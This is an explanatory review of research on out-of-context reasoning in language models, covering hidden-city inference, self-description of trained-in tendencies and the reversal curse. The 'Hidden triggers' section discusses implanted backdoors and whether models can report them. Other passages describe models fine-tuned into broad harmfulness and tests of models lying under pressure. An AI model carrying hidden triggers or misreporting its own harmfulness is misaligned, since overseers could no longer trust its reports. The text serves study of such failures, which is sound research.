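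Based on this comparison, the researchers also think that the models probably worked out the latent facts during fine-tuning. If a fine-tuned model recalled its training examples when questioned and worked out the city then, putting those examples in the prompt should have helped at least as much as fine-tuning did, but it helped less.

GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the team compared them. The team did not include the functions task because fine-tuning GPT-4 on the 19 functions would have cost too much. On the cities task, GPT-4 did better partly because it had learned the distances more accurately, with a typical error of about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 answered the new questions better even though it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was no better at stating the exact bias of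 a coin. And when the team repeated the parity task on Llama 3, the 8-billion-weight version stated the variables' values more accurately than the 70-billion-weight version.

The team later wrote that basically every task it tried had worked once it adjusted the difficulty, so these five are less likely to be rare successes among many failures. But the successes were partial and depended on how the questions were worded, and the team doubted that models of the time could do anything like this in situations where it would be dangerous.

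### Describing a trained-in tendency

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues, again including Evans, tested whether models could infer a latent fact about themselves. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour that the data never described, then asked the models what they were like. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to take risky options gave answers such as "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives the best-known example, in which a model trained to write insecure code said, "The code I write is insecure".

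Again, the models were never trained to describe themselves. When a model learns to choose a 50% chance of a large prize over a smaller certain one, the loss depends only on the choice, so it would be just as low if the model still described itself as cautious.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three main settings on open models. They used Google's Gemma 2 for risky choices between lotteries and for a word game, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 for insecure code. In the word game, the model has to get its conversation partner to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself or letting the partner guess what it is trying to do.

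The researchers then measured the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour. With ordinary fine-tuning across all layers, this was 100% for risk, 82% for insecure code, 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". When fine-tuning could make only one simple kind of change to a single layer, the shares were 100%, 85%, 66% and 56%, so the effect doesn't need extensive retraining.

Some of the questions are better evidence than others. One of those about risk was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model that has learned to pick the risky option in every pair could answer "risk" out of the same habit, without representing anything about itself. Researchers call this causal bypassing, where an intervention makes a model's self-report accurate without the report depending on the state it describes. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* discusses this objection,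 which it credits to Morris and Plunkett, for a related test in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal computation and ask whether it notices anything. The post reports a failure to reproduce the effect on that model.

The word game is harder to explain away. Some of its questions asked for a film whose title contains the word the user is meant to say, or for a dictionary definition of that word. A model that had only learned to steer conversations towards "ring" while avoiding the word wouldn't obviously be able to answer either. The models did worst on these questions, though they still got most of them right.

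Bozoukov and colleagues took a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity, that reproduced the effect of the risk training. When they added it to a model and asked about its code, the model described the code as insecure in only about 20% of its answers. The vector from the code training likewise made a model describe itself as risk-seeking only about 10% of the time. Each self-description seemed to be tied to its own subject, so the training had neither simply made the models say bad things about themselves nor given them a general ability to report on their behaviour.

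### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If models could report their own backdoors, developers would have an easy way to find them. Betley and colleagues found that models could sometimes report correctly whether they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent from the prompt, but couldn't output the trigger itself without extra help.

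The second finding looks a lot like the reversal curse. The trigger comes before the behaviour in the training data, so to name the trigger when asked about the behaviour, the model would have to recall the pair in reverse order. If this is the explanation, a single fine-tuned model can show both findings by describing how it tends to behave while failing to name the trigger.

Later work suggests that both halves of the result are fragile. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) defines "backdoor self-awareness" strictly, as correctly stating the implanted trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it, and finds that one method of fine-tuning was not enough to produce it. In the discussion of *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a LessWrong post, someone involved in the work wrote that training with the original paper's setup "still doesn't work", and suspected that risk-taking was a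 bad choice of behaviour for the test. Another participant pointed out that training in a backdoor also somewhat changes how the model behaves without the trigger. Whether a model says it has a backdoor or denies it, it may therefore be reporting that general change.

### Self-descriptions that follow behaviour and some that don't

If a model's self-description depends on its behaviour, it should change back when the behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, both of which make models more harmful in general. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the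 models' replies were and how harmful the models rated themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

The original models scored close to zero on both measured harmfulness and self-rating. After training on wrong trivia answers, they averaged 0.71 for measured harmfulness and 0.62 for self-rating. After training on insecure code, the averages were 0.39 and 0.36. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79, much higher than Treutlein's 0.16 for functions.

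The trivia result has an alternative explanation, because those models had learned to answer questions incorrectly. A model that would otherwise call itself good could call itself evil just because that is the wrong answer. The researchers asked in several ways, including one where the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits. But a model trained to give wrong answers could also choose the wrong language. The models trained on insecure code are better evidence because they hadn't practised giving wrong answers, though their self-ratings rose less.

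After the models were retrained on correct trivia answers to repair them, their average self-rated harmfulness fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, which described themselves as much less harmful than they were. The smallest model trained on code was slightly more harmful after the repair than before it. A developer who relied on self-ratings to check the repair would have been misled in just the cases where it had failed.

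*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where steering changed a model's behaviour or its self-description with almost no effect on the other. The study used steering vectors on four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and measured each effect against the spread of effects from random vectors. Effects under 3.5 units counted as no better than random. Vectors built from a model's own risky and cautious choices in a gambling task had a median effect of 42 units on its gambling and only 1.8 on its answers to personality questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and their behaviour in none.

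Nobody fine-tuned these models, and the vectors that Bozoukov and colleagues derived from fine-tuning did change self-descriptions, so this isn't a failed replication. The vectors built from choices may also have been too narrow to count as a taste for risk. They kept only 7% of their effect on a second gambling task, so they may have encoded something closer to "turn over more cards". But the results do show that a model can change how much risk it takes without changing what it says about itself. Whether its self-description also changes probably depends on how the change in risk-taking came about.

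The results that cast the most doubt on self-knowledge come from models that nobody had trained to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine sets of tests, covering behaviours such as giving in to a user who wrongly insists, or lying under pressure, and asked 12 models how often they would do these things in various situations. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better still, at 0.35. The largest models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

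These models had not just been fine-tuned to have a tendency they could report, and their task was harder. Someone who knows that they are a risk-taker may still be unable to say which of twenty bets they would accept. So the results don't contradict those of Betley and colleagues, but they limit what we can conclude from that earlier work. A model may correctly describe a tendency that fine-tuning has strongly reinforced, yet predict the rest of its behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar also tried fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of the recorded behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before.

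## The view that facts are stored as one-way lookups

Neel Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering the computations inside language models, gave one of the earliest explanations of these results in a thread on September 24, 2023, the same month the reversal curse was named. In his view, a model that learns "A is B" stores a lookup-table entry in its weights that leads from A to B. A phone book similarly makes it easy to find a person's number but impractical to find whose number you have. The model would have to learn an entry from B to A separately.

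### How a model might look up Tom Cruise's mother

GPT-4 and most other language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which process the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

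Nanda's sketch of how such a model gets from Tom Cruise to his mother has four steps:

1. "Cruise" could belong to many names, so an early attention head copies to that position the information that the previous token was "Tom".
2. A neuron responds only when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
3. The neuron's output promotes "Mary" as the next token to write, "Lee" as the one after that, and "Pfeiffer" as the third.
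4. "Mary" feeds directly into the final probabilities. Once the model has written it, late attention heads carry "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" forward to the positions where they are due.

The sketch is simplified. It leaves out the word "mother", and a real model probably spreads the job over many neurons. But it shows where the asymmetry comes from. What a neuron adds to the list at its token is roughly

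v × max(0, k·x − c)

where x is the list as it stands, k and v are weights that training adjusts, and c is a threshold. For this entry, k matches "Tom" followed by "Cruise", and v promotes "Mary". If the prompt is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", x doesn't match k and the neuron adds nothing. The reverse fact would need a neuron whose k matches "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and whose v promotes "Tom". Models read names mostly in early layers and write them mostly in late ones, with different weights, and a gradient update that strengthens the forward entry does not create the reverse one.

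The one-way lookup view fits the finding that, when models were asked to reverse a fact, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. It also explains why models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, since an attention head can find the subject of the earlier sentence and copy it to the output, whatever the name is. Multiple-choice options help with facts learned name-first because each name on the list can trigger the lookup from that name to its description.

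*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a blog post from October 2023, takes a similar view but emphasizes fame more. It argues that "Tom Cruise" prompts a model to recall many facts because knowing them helps it predict a lot of text, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" appears too rarely to justify the capacity. This may partly explain the reversal curse for real celebrities, but not for the invented ones.

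If the two directions are separate entries, they should stay separate even in a model that can answer both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* tested this in models that had overcome the curse through bidirectional training. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it completed a fact and just before it completed the reversed fact. Averaged over 20 facts, the two patterns were far apart. They then subtracted one pattern from the other and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the result from the difference between two unrelated facts. The classifier did no better than chance for the autoregressive model, so no standard step seemed to lead from a fact to its reverse.

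I would expect some distance between the fact's two directions even if the model stored them in a single record, because it was about to write a different name in each case. The paper acknowledges that the classifier could also have missed a more complicated step. But a shared record should have brought the two directions closer together than two unrelated facts, and the researchers found little sign of that.

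### Reading a name and writing it

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, ask why a model would need two entries. They trace the curse to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, which is how a network connects pieces of information about the same thing when it holds them in different places. A transformer forms one representation of a person when it reads her name and another when it is about to write it, and nothing in its design ensures that the two match.

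In their first experiment, Wang and Sun replaced names with lists of numbers. Each invented entity had a single list, whether it was the subject of a fact or the answer. They trained small transformers on facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about a second group in one direction only, then tested the missing direction. The models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. A model with one layer did about as well as a model with 18.

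Next, they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Every version of the standard model now failed completely, even those with parts built to recognize and write names. So predicting from left to right doesn't rule out reversal, and the asymmetry is less fundamental than Nanda took it to be. Reversal is possible if the model represents an entity the same way as input and as output.

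Wang and Sun think that shared tokens cause a second problem. Suppose a model builds its representations of two people, a and b, with the same neurons, which respond to their names with the activation patterns α and β. A gradient update with step size η then changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss. The first term is the change that would lower the loss on facts about a. The second is the change meant for b, which leaks into a in proportion to the overlap α·β. People with similar names have a larger overlap, so learning about one of them disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

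To make reading and writing match, Wang and Sun trained their model to predict the representation it would form on reading a name, instead of the name's tokens. The design is based on Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It restored much of the ability to reverse facts, but deeper models benefited less, and some lost nearly all of the benefit when 20 entities shared each token. Making the network wider helped only slightly. A memory layer, which in effect gives each name its own slot, helped most, although it had almost the same number of effective weights as the two widened layers Wang and Sun compared it with.

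They acknowledge how much they built in by hand. The design requires knowing where in the network a name becomes a concept, and the memory layer assumes that each name stands for a different thing, which is false for Tom Cruise's mother, who has several names. The experiments show that a mismatch between reading and writing can produce the curse in small models, but it is still a conjecture that it does so in GPT-4.

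A remedy that uses no reversed text or facts supports them. In 2023, Nanda couldn't think of a way to fix the curse. When a commenter on LessWrong proposed training on reversed text, Nanda agreed that this would work but thought it sidestepped the problem, much like adding the reversed facts to the data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but to predict them a model has to connect reading "Alice" with writing "Alice". A model with 1 billion weights then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when it trained on the forward facts alone.

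Ma and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training on forward facts alone, the correct reversed answer ties exactly with the wrong ones, much as in the experiments on invented celebrities. Adding the identity sentences breaks the tie. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" and relies on training's bias toward simple weights, so the lookup view alone would not have predicted the result.

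### What the view implies about hidden cities

Nanda's thread was about recall, and it alone implies nothing about the hidden cities. No training document paired City 50337 with Paris, so there was no such fact to look up. Someone who held the stronger view that models learn only one-way lookups would have predicted that the model would fail to identify the city, because training would have given it thousands of entries such as "City 50337 and Sydney: 16,900 km" but none leading from City 50337 to "Paris".

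To explain the successes, the view needs an account of what fine-tuning stored in those cases. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a 2025 study that Nanda supervised, offers one. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the tasks involving risky choices, cities and functions, and on a backdoor task. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In many runs they put the extra weights in only one layer, which let them see exactly what fine-tuning added to the model's activity there.

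The researchers recorded this addition at 20 tokens of a training prompt and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. In all the tasks they checked this way, which excluded the backdoor, the additions nearly always lay along a single line, so fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector. If it had stored many separate facts, the additions should have pointed in many directions. They then trained steering vectors directly, with no other change to the model, and these did at least as well as LoRA on every task except the backdoor.

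They hypothesize that Gemma already had a representation of risk, which it used for many purposes, and that fine-tuning activated it. This would have improved the choices that training rewarded and also changed the model's description of itself, which depends on the same representation. In one run on cautious choices, the ten tokens closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The same method produced gibberish for the Tokyo vector.

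For the cities and functions, the researchers added the trained steering vector only at the tokens of the code name. The result looks a lot like one of Nanda's lookups, since reading "City 50337" triggers an output. But that output is a direction that works like "Paris", whereas Tom Cruise's entry leads to the tokens of a name.

There are several reasons for caution:

- When LoRA could change all the layers, Gemma showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about cities or functions. The steering vectors therefore explain successes that appeared under restricted training, and GPT-3.5 may have reached its successes in another way.
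- The obvious vector for a code name that stands for London is the activity for "London" minus the activity for the code name. The trained vectors barely resembled vectors of this kind, or each other when the researchers repeated the training. Whatever fine-tuning finds, it isn't simply the model's usual representation of London.
- If one direction drove everything a model knew about a function, models that computed it well should also have defined it well. Treutlein found only a weak link between the two in GPT-3.5.
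- On the backdoor task, both methods taught Gemma the behaviour almost perfectly, but it reported having a backdoor less accurately than the original model did. The account is untested there, because there was no success to explain.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) give better evidence that existing representations matter in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the models on sentences about an invented novel in which, for example, the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences didn't mention continents. They then asked the models about places left out of the training sentences, such as Munich.

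Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had measured how well a linear probe, a simple classifier, could identify the continent from the model's activity on a place name. In each of 11 open models, this measure predicted which of 70 relations would generalize, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's ability to state the original fact predicted this less well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. The models' mistakes also tended to follow the probe's. The model's wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the places.

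A measurement taken before training can therefore indicate which inferences a model will draw. But every prompt named the place, so these were all forward questions. The result extends the lookup view to more successful inferences but doesn't test what the view implies about reversal.

### Chains of lookups

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied deduction instead. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. They attribute this ability to three groups of components. "Informative" components store the new fact, "upstream" components recognize John Doe's name in the question and use it to look up the fact, and "downstream" components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Only the informative components need to change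 during fine-tuning.

This is two lookups in a row, and their order in the network matters. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, while holding some layers fixed. They then measured where the model ranked the correct conclusion among 20 options, where 0 is the best rank and guessing averages 9.5.

| Layers held fixed | New fact used first (John Doe → Tokyo → Japanese) | New fact used second (Tower Bridge → London → John Doe) |
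|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model still learned the new facts perfectly when either the early or the late layers were frozen. But a fact stored in the late layers came too late to serve as the first step of an inference, and a fact stored in the early layers was of little use as the second step. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact in both groups of layers.

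They also proposed how the upstream and downstream components arise. When a model that has already stored a fact encounters one of its implications in pretraining, it can memorize the implication or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If models learn to derive implications this way, they should do so only when facts come before their implications.

To test this, Feng and colleagues invented a rule that paired each city with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied a second made-up statement linking John Doe to the tiger. They trained models on facts and implications for 80 people, then on the facts alone for 20 more. As predicted, models that had seen all the implications first were much worse at inferring the new people's animals. These models still had some ability to do it, which the researchers suspect comes from a second mechanism they haven't identified.

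They also predicted that the ability to derive implications should transfer between models. They computed how the weights changed while a model learned the implications, then added that change to a copy trained on different facts about the same people. The average rank of the conclusions that followed from the copy's own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, they added the change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, and the rank was 8.38.

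These are real predictions because either test could have contradicted the hypothesis. But the results depended heavily on the learning rate, and the effects were weaker in three other models.

Taken alone, the hypothesis seems to predict, wrongly, that models can reverse the facts they learn. The web states many facts in both orders, so models must often have seen a reversed fact after learning the forward version, and by the hypothesis they should have learned to derive one from the other. Feng and colleagues mention the curse as a case where generalization is absent, but do not explain why. The lookup view can explain it, because upstream components can query the store only with the name an entry is stored under, and a reversed question doesn't contain that name.

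The binding account may also explain a failure that the chain of lookups does not. If fine-tuning stores each fact in both early and late layers, a model should be able to combine two new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that models could not do this when the facts came from separate documents, but had some success when both appeared in the same one. I suspect the problem is the middle entity, which is the answer in one fact and the subject of the other. If that entity is newly invented, the model has had no chance to connect the two roles, whereas pretraining has already connected them for Tokyo. Ma and colleagues' identity sentences fit this guess, since they were borrowed from earlier work that used them to help models combine facts.

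### One theory or two?

On this combined view, a model attaches what it learns about a thing to that thing's name, and can use it only when the name is in the prompt. It may attach the tokens of an answer, or a direction that represents something it already knew, which later layers can use to look up more. The model can therefore identify City 50337 as Paris when a question contains the code name, but it can't name Daphne Barrington when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, because her name isn't in the question. The view also predicts that a model that can say City 50337 is Paris should fail when asked for the number of Paris without answer options.

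I still count it as two theories. The lookup part explains why an entry works only one way, but not why training on distances would produce a direction for Paris. Thousands of separate entries for the distances could have fitted the training examples just as well. Gemma and GPT-3.5 already represent Paris, which makes the better solution available, but something about training has to favour it, and Nanda doesn't say in the thread what that is. Someone who held only the lookup view in 2023 had good reason to expect reversal to fail, but no particular reason to expect models to infer the hidden cities. The account based on directions appeared in July 2025, a year after the result it explains.

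## The view that training builds only what lowers the loss

The loss-usefulness account starts from what training rewards rather than from how the trained model stores facts. Gradient updates serve only to lower the loss, so an ability should appear if it helps with the predictions the model is trained to make, and otherwise only by accident.

Someone who has seen the training data but not the result can use this view to predict whether a model will gain a given ability. They list the tokens the model has to predict, along with the text before each one, and imagine two models that differ only in whether they have the ability. They would expect the ability to appear if the model that has it would predict the listed tokens better, but not otherwise.

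The rule implies that a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", a sentence about an invented celebrity, won't learn to name the film's director. The model has to predict the film after the name, and being able to name the director wouldn't help it predict any token in that sentence. Berglund and colleagues sketched much the same explanation when they reported the curse. They wrote that when a model trains on "A is B", the gradient update is "myopic". It depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. The update therefore need not add information about A to the model's representation of B, even though it would make sense for that representation to contain it. The rule also fits the finding that bidirectional training doesn't help if the model never has to predict the first entity.

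The account can also explain why models reverse facts in a prompt easily. Documents often repeat a fact in a different order. For example, a text might call Valentina Tereshkova the first woman to travel to space, then start its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A model that can reverse what it has just read will predict her name better there, so the skill lowers the loss in pretraining.

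### A single update

A very small model is enough to show the asymmetry. It has one adjustable number, W[x,y], for each ordered pair of tokens, which is the score of y as the next token after x. The model turns scores into probabilities with the usual formula:

p(y after x) = exp(W[x,y]) / Σ exp(W[x,z]), summed over every token z

Suppose there are four tokens, A, B, C and D, and all the scores start at 0. Every token then has a probability of 0.25 after any other. Now train the model on "A then B", where the loss is −ln p(B after A). The slope of this loss is p(B after A) − 1, or −0.75, for W[A,B]. For each of the other scores in row A, it is that token's probability, 0.25. With a step size of 1, the update subtracts these slopes from the scores:

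| Change in the score of | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after A | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A rises from 25% to about 48%. A second update adds only 0.52 to W[A,B], because B's probability is already higher, and raises that probability to about 65%. Row B never changes, because its scores don't appear in the loss. After a thousand updates, B would be almost certain to follow A, but A would be no more likely after B than any other token. In the experiments on invented celebrities, the right name was likewise no more likely than a random one.

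This model is weak support for the point because each pair of tokens has its own number, which rules out generalization. Real models use the same weights for many facts, so an update on one fact might also help with its reverse.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) that the asymmetry can persist when facts share weights. In their simplest model, each token is a fixed random vector of d numbers with a length of about 1. The score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where the same matrix Θ is used for every pair of tokens. An update on "x then y" with step size η adds roughly η·xyᵀ to Θ. This raises the score of y after x by about η, and the score of x after y by about η(x·y)². Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so (x·y)² is about 1/d on average. With 1,000 dimensions, the reverse direction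 gains about a thousandth as much as the forward one.

Their theorem covers the whole of training. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the loss on one reversed fact that training leaves out. For any small ε, if d is large enough, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value, and the reversal loss would still be at least 93% of where it began. This holds even though the training set contains every other fact in both orders. It also holds if the model already grasps reversal for older facts, as long as it starts near chance on the new ones.

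Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, then tested full 24-layer transformers built like OpenAI's GPT-2. The training set had 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through it, the models gave the correct answers a probability close to 1 in the trained direction but did no better than a uniform guess in the missing direction.

They see two other ways to remove the asymmetry, both with drawbacks. Developers could force the weights to treat two relations as inverses, but would have to do this for every such pair in the language. They could also make the loss symmetric, but a model trained on "John is tall" might then learn to write "tall is John".

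The same method shows that training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately doesn't make the simplified transformer answer C when asked directly about A. This agrees with Balesni, Korbak and Evans, who found that models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents. But the simplified models may be too limited to explain the successes. None of them could have named City 50337 after training on its distances to other cities, because nothing in them connects a distance to a place.

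### Finding a city on a map

To explain the hidden cities, we need a model in which many predictions share one vector. Suppose the model already has an internal map and can compute the distance between any two points on it. When it reads "City 50337", it places a marker at some point c, and training can only move that marker. Each training statement gives the correct distance d from a known town at s. If the loss is half the squared error in the distance, an update with a step size of 1 moves the marker directly towards or away from the town until the distance is right:

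new c = s + d × (c − s) / |c − s|

For example, the hidden city might be at (3, 4) on a flat map measured in thousands of kilometres. If the marker starts at (1, 1), it is about 3,600 km away.

| Training statement | Marker after the update | Distance from the hidden city |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km from the town at (0, 0) | (3.54, 3.54) | 709 km |
| 4,000 km from the town at (3, 0) | (3.60, 3.95) | 601 km |
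| 3,000 km from the town at (0, 4) | (3.00, 3.96) | 38 km |

Each update corrects one distance, and no single update contains the city's position. But all the updates move the same marker, which can stop only where the three circles meet. With noisy distances and smaller steps, as in real training, the marker would settle close to the point that best fits the distances.

Finding this point lowers the loss, because a model with its marker in the right place predicts all the distances well. The model could also lower the loss by memorizing each distance separately. The account can be defended on the grounds that training should favor the marker because the model learns it faster. GPT-3.5 trained on about 5,000 statements per city. All of them move the marker, mostly towards the same place, while only those about Sydney affect a separate entry for the distance to Sydney.

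This doesn't yet explain how the model can answer "Paris", because being able to do so doesn't lower the loss in fine-tuning. Strictly applied, the rule predicts that the model will learn where City 50337 is without being able to name it. To predict the correct result, the account must also assume that the model already associates locations with names. Once training has placed City 50337 at Paris's location, the model can then name it without further training.

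### Connecting a name to an existing idea

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed an explanation of this kind in an online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*. In Byrnes's example, a function f subtracts 176 from its input. The model's earliest layers process "f", slightly later layers represent the idea "x − 176", and the remaining layers use that idea to infer and produce the answer. Byrnes thinks all of this exists before fine-tuning except the link from "f" to the idea. At first, "f" activates a huge number of ideas very slightly. Each update then strengthens the connection between "f" and the idea that predicts the outputs.

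The function "x − 176" doesn't need to have appeared in the model's pretraining data. GPT-4 gives sensible answers about it, so the model must have some way to represent it. Language models can also handle combinations that were probably never in their training text, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate.

Another participant in the discussion called it a coincidence that the model could write down the definition at all, since fine-tuning hadn't required it. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that a model needs to connect the idea of a function with its written form to predict computer code and maths homework, so the ability to state the definition did lower the loss in pretraining.

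The steering vectors in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* support this view. The paper's hypothesis about risk applies the same reasoning to models' descriptions of their own behaviour. That reasoning also explains why models struggle to name their own hidden triggers, since nothing in pretraining connected the behaviour to the odd phrase that triggers it.

This explanation fits the details less well. A member of the team behind the experiments replied that the models were much more reliable at predicting the training data than at stating what they had inferred. If fine-tuning activated the right idea, the models should be able to define it easily. Yet GPT-3.5 could almost never define x + 5, although it can surely write "x + 5", and Treutlein found only a weak link between computing a function and defining it. The biased coins are a similar problem, since the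 models' weights encoded a difference that their answers barely showed. Perhaps fine-tuning activates only an approximation of the right idea, which is enough to predict the outputs but not to produce the right words.

### Learning what is not yet needed

Psychologists have studied a similar question in rats since the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the food or water they needed. They had learned where it was before that knowledge was of any use to them. Psychologists call this latent learning.

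Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that AI systems mostly lack this ability. In their view, a system learns information only to the extent that it is relevant to the current task, and later applies it only if the new task provides an explicit cue or an association. This is close to the view that training builds only what lowers the loss, but it gives cues a broader role.

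Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" The model can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless the original sentence is in its prompt. They think this would be true even if the model had predicted "Who taught Aristotle?" as a likely next question during training, because predicting a question doesn't store its answer.

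They tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. In one test, they combined 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations into 20,000 facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". The models trained on all of these facts and 19,800 of their reversals ("fep are meeker than dax"). In an eighth of the training sequences, a fact and its reversal appeared together. Accuracy on the 200 reversals left out of training was still close to zero.

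Another test used 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols to outputs from a set of 128. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, some used it to encode a message, and some did both. For some codebooks, a few pairs appeared in the lists but never in an encoded message. The models could recite these pairs from memory, and could encode with them when the list was in the prompt. But they again scored close to zero when they had to encode a message with these pairs from memory.

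The codebook result is hard for the lookup view to explain, because nothing is reversed. Reciting the list and encoding a message both go from the input symbol to the output symbol, so a one-way entry should work for both. Supporters of the lookup view could reply that the entry also depends on the document's format. The loss-usefulness account explains the result more directly, since the models never had to encode with those pairs from memory during training. The result also fits the premise about existing ideas, because these models had no earlier training and a random code has no name or description for them to connect it to.

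Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of the rats' maze. Simulated agents learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, passing the other five many times. Some of the agents also had to reconstruct everything they saw, so they couldn't ignore those five. When asked to find them, even these agents did much worse than they did with the other 15.

### The same facts in training and in the prompt

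A few months earlier, an overlapping team had compared fine-tuning with prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 sentences about the invented celebrities. They then gave it a description and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with the probabilities it assigned to three wrong ones, without listing the names in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. Whatever the description, it always gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce as answers. A model without this fine-tuning was right nearly every time when the whole dataset was in its prompt.

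The near-zero score is better evidence for the account than a score at chance would be. Gemini had learned in training to produce certain names after descriptions, and it kept producing them when they were wrong. It therefore scored below chance on celebrities whose names had only ever come before their descriptions.

The team overcame the curse by having a model write rephrasings and reversals of each fact and then training on those too. The account predicts this, since the reversed facts are now part of the text the model learns to predict. When the team did this on a larger dataset, training on each sentence separately helped. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that in a longer document, the earlier sentences make the later ones easy to predict, so the model learns less from the later ones. The same effect made the second update in the four-token model smaller than the first. Without the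 added sentences, though, splitting the documents sometimes made the results worse.

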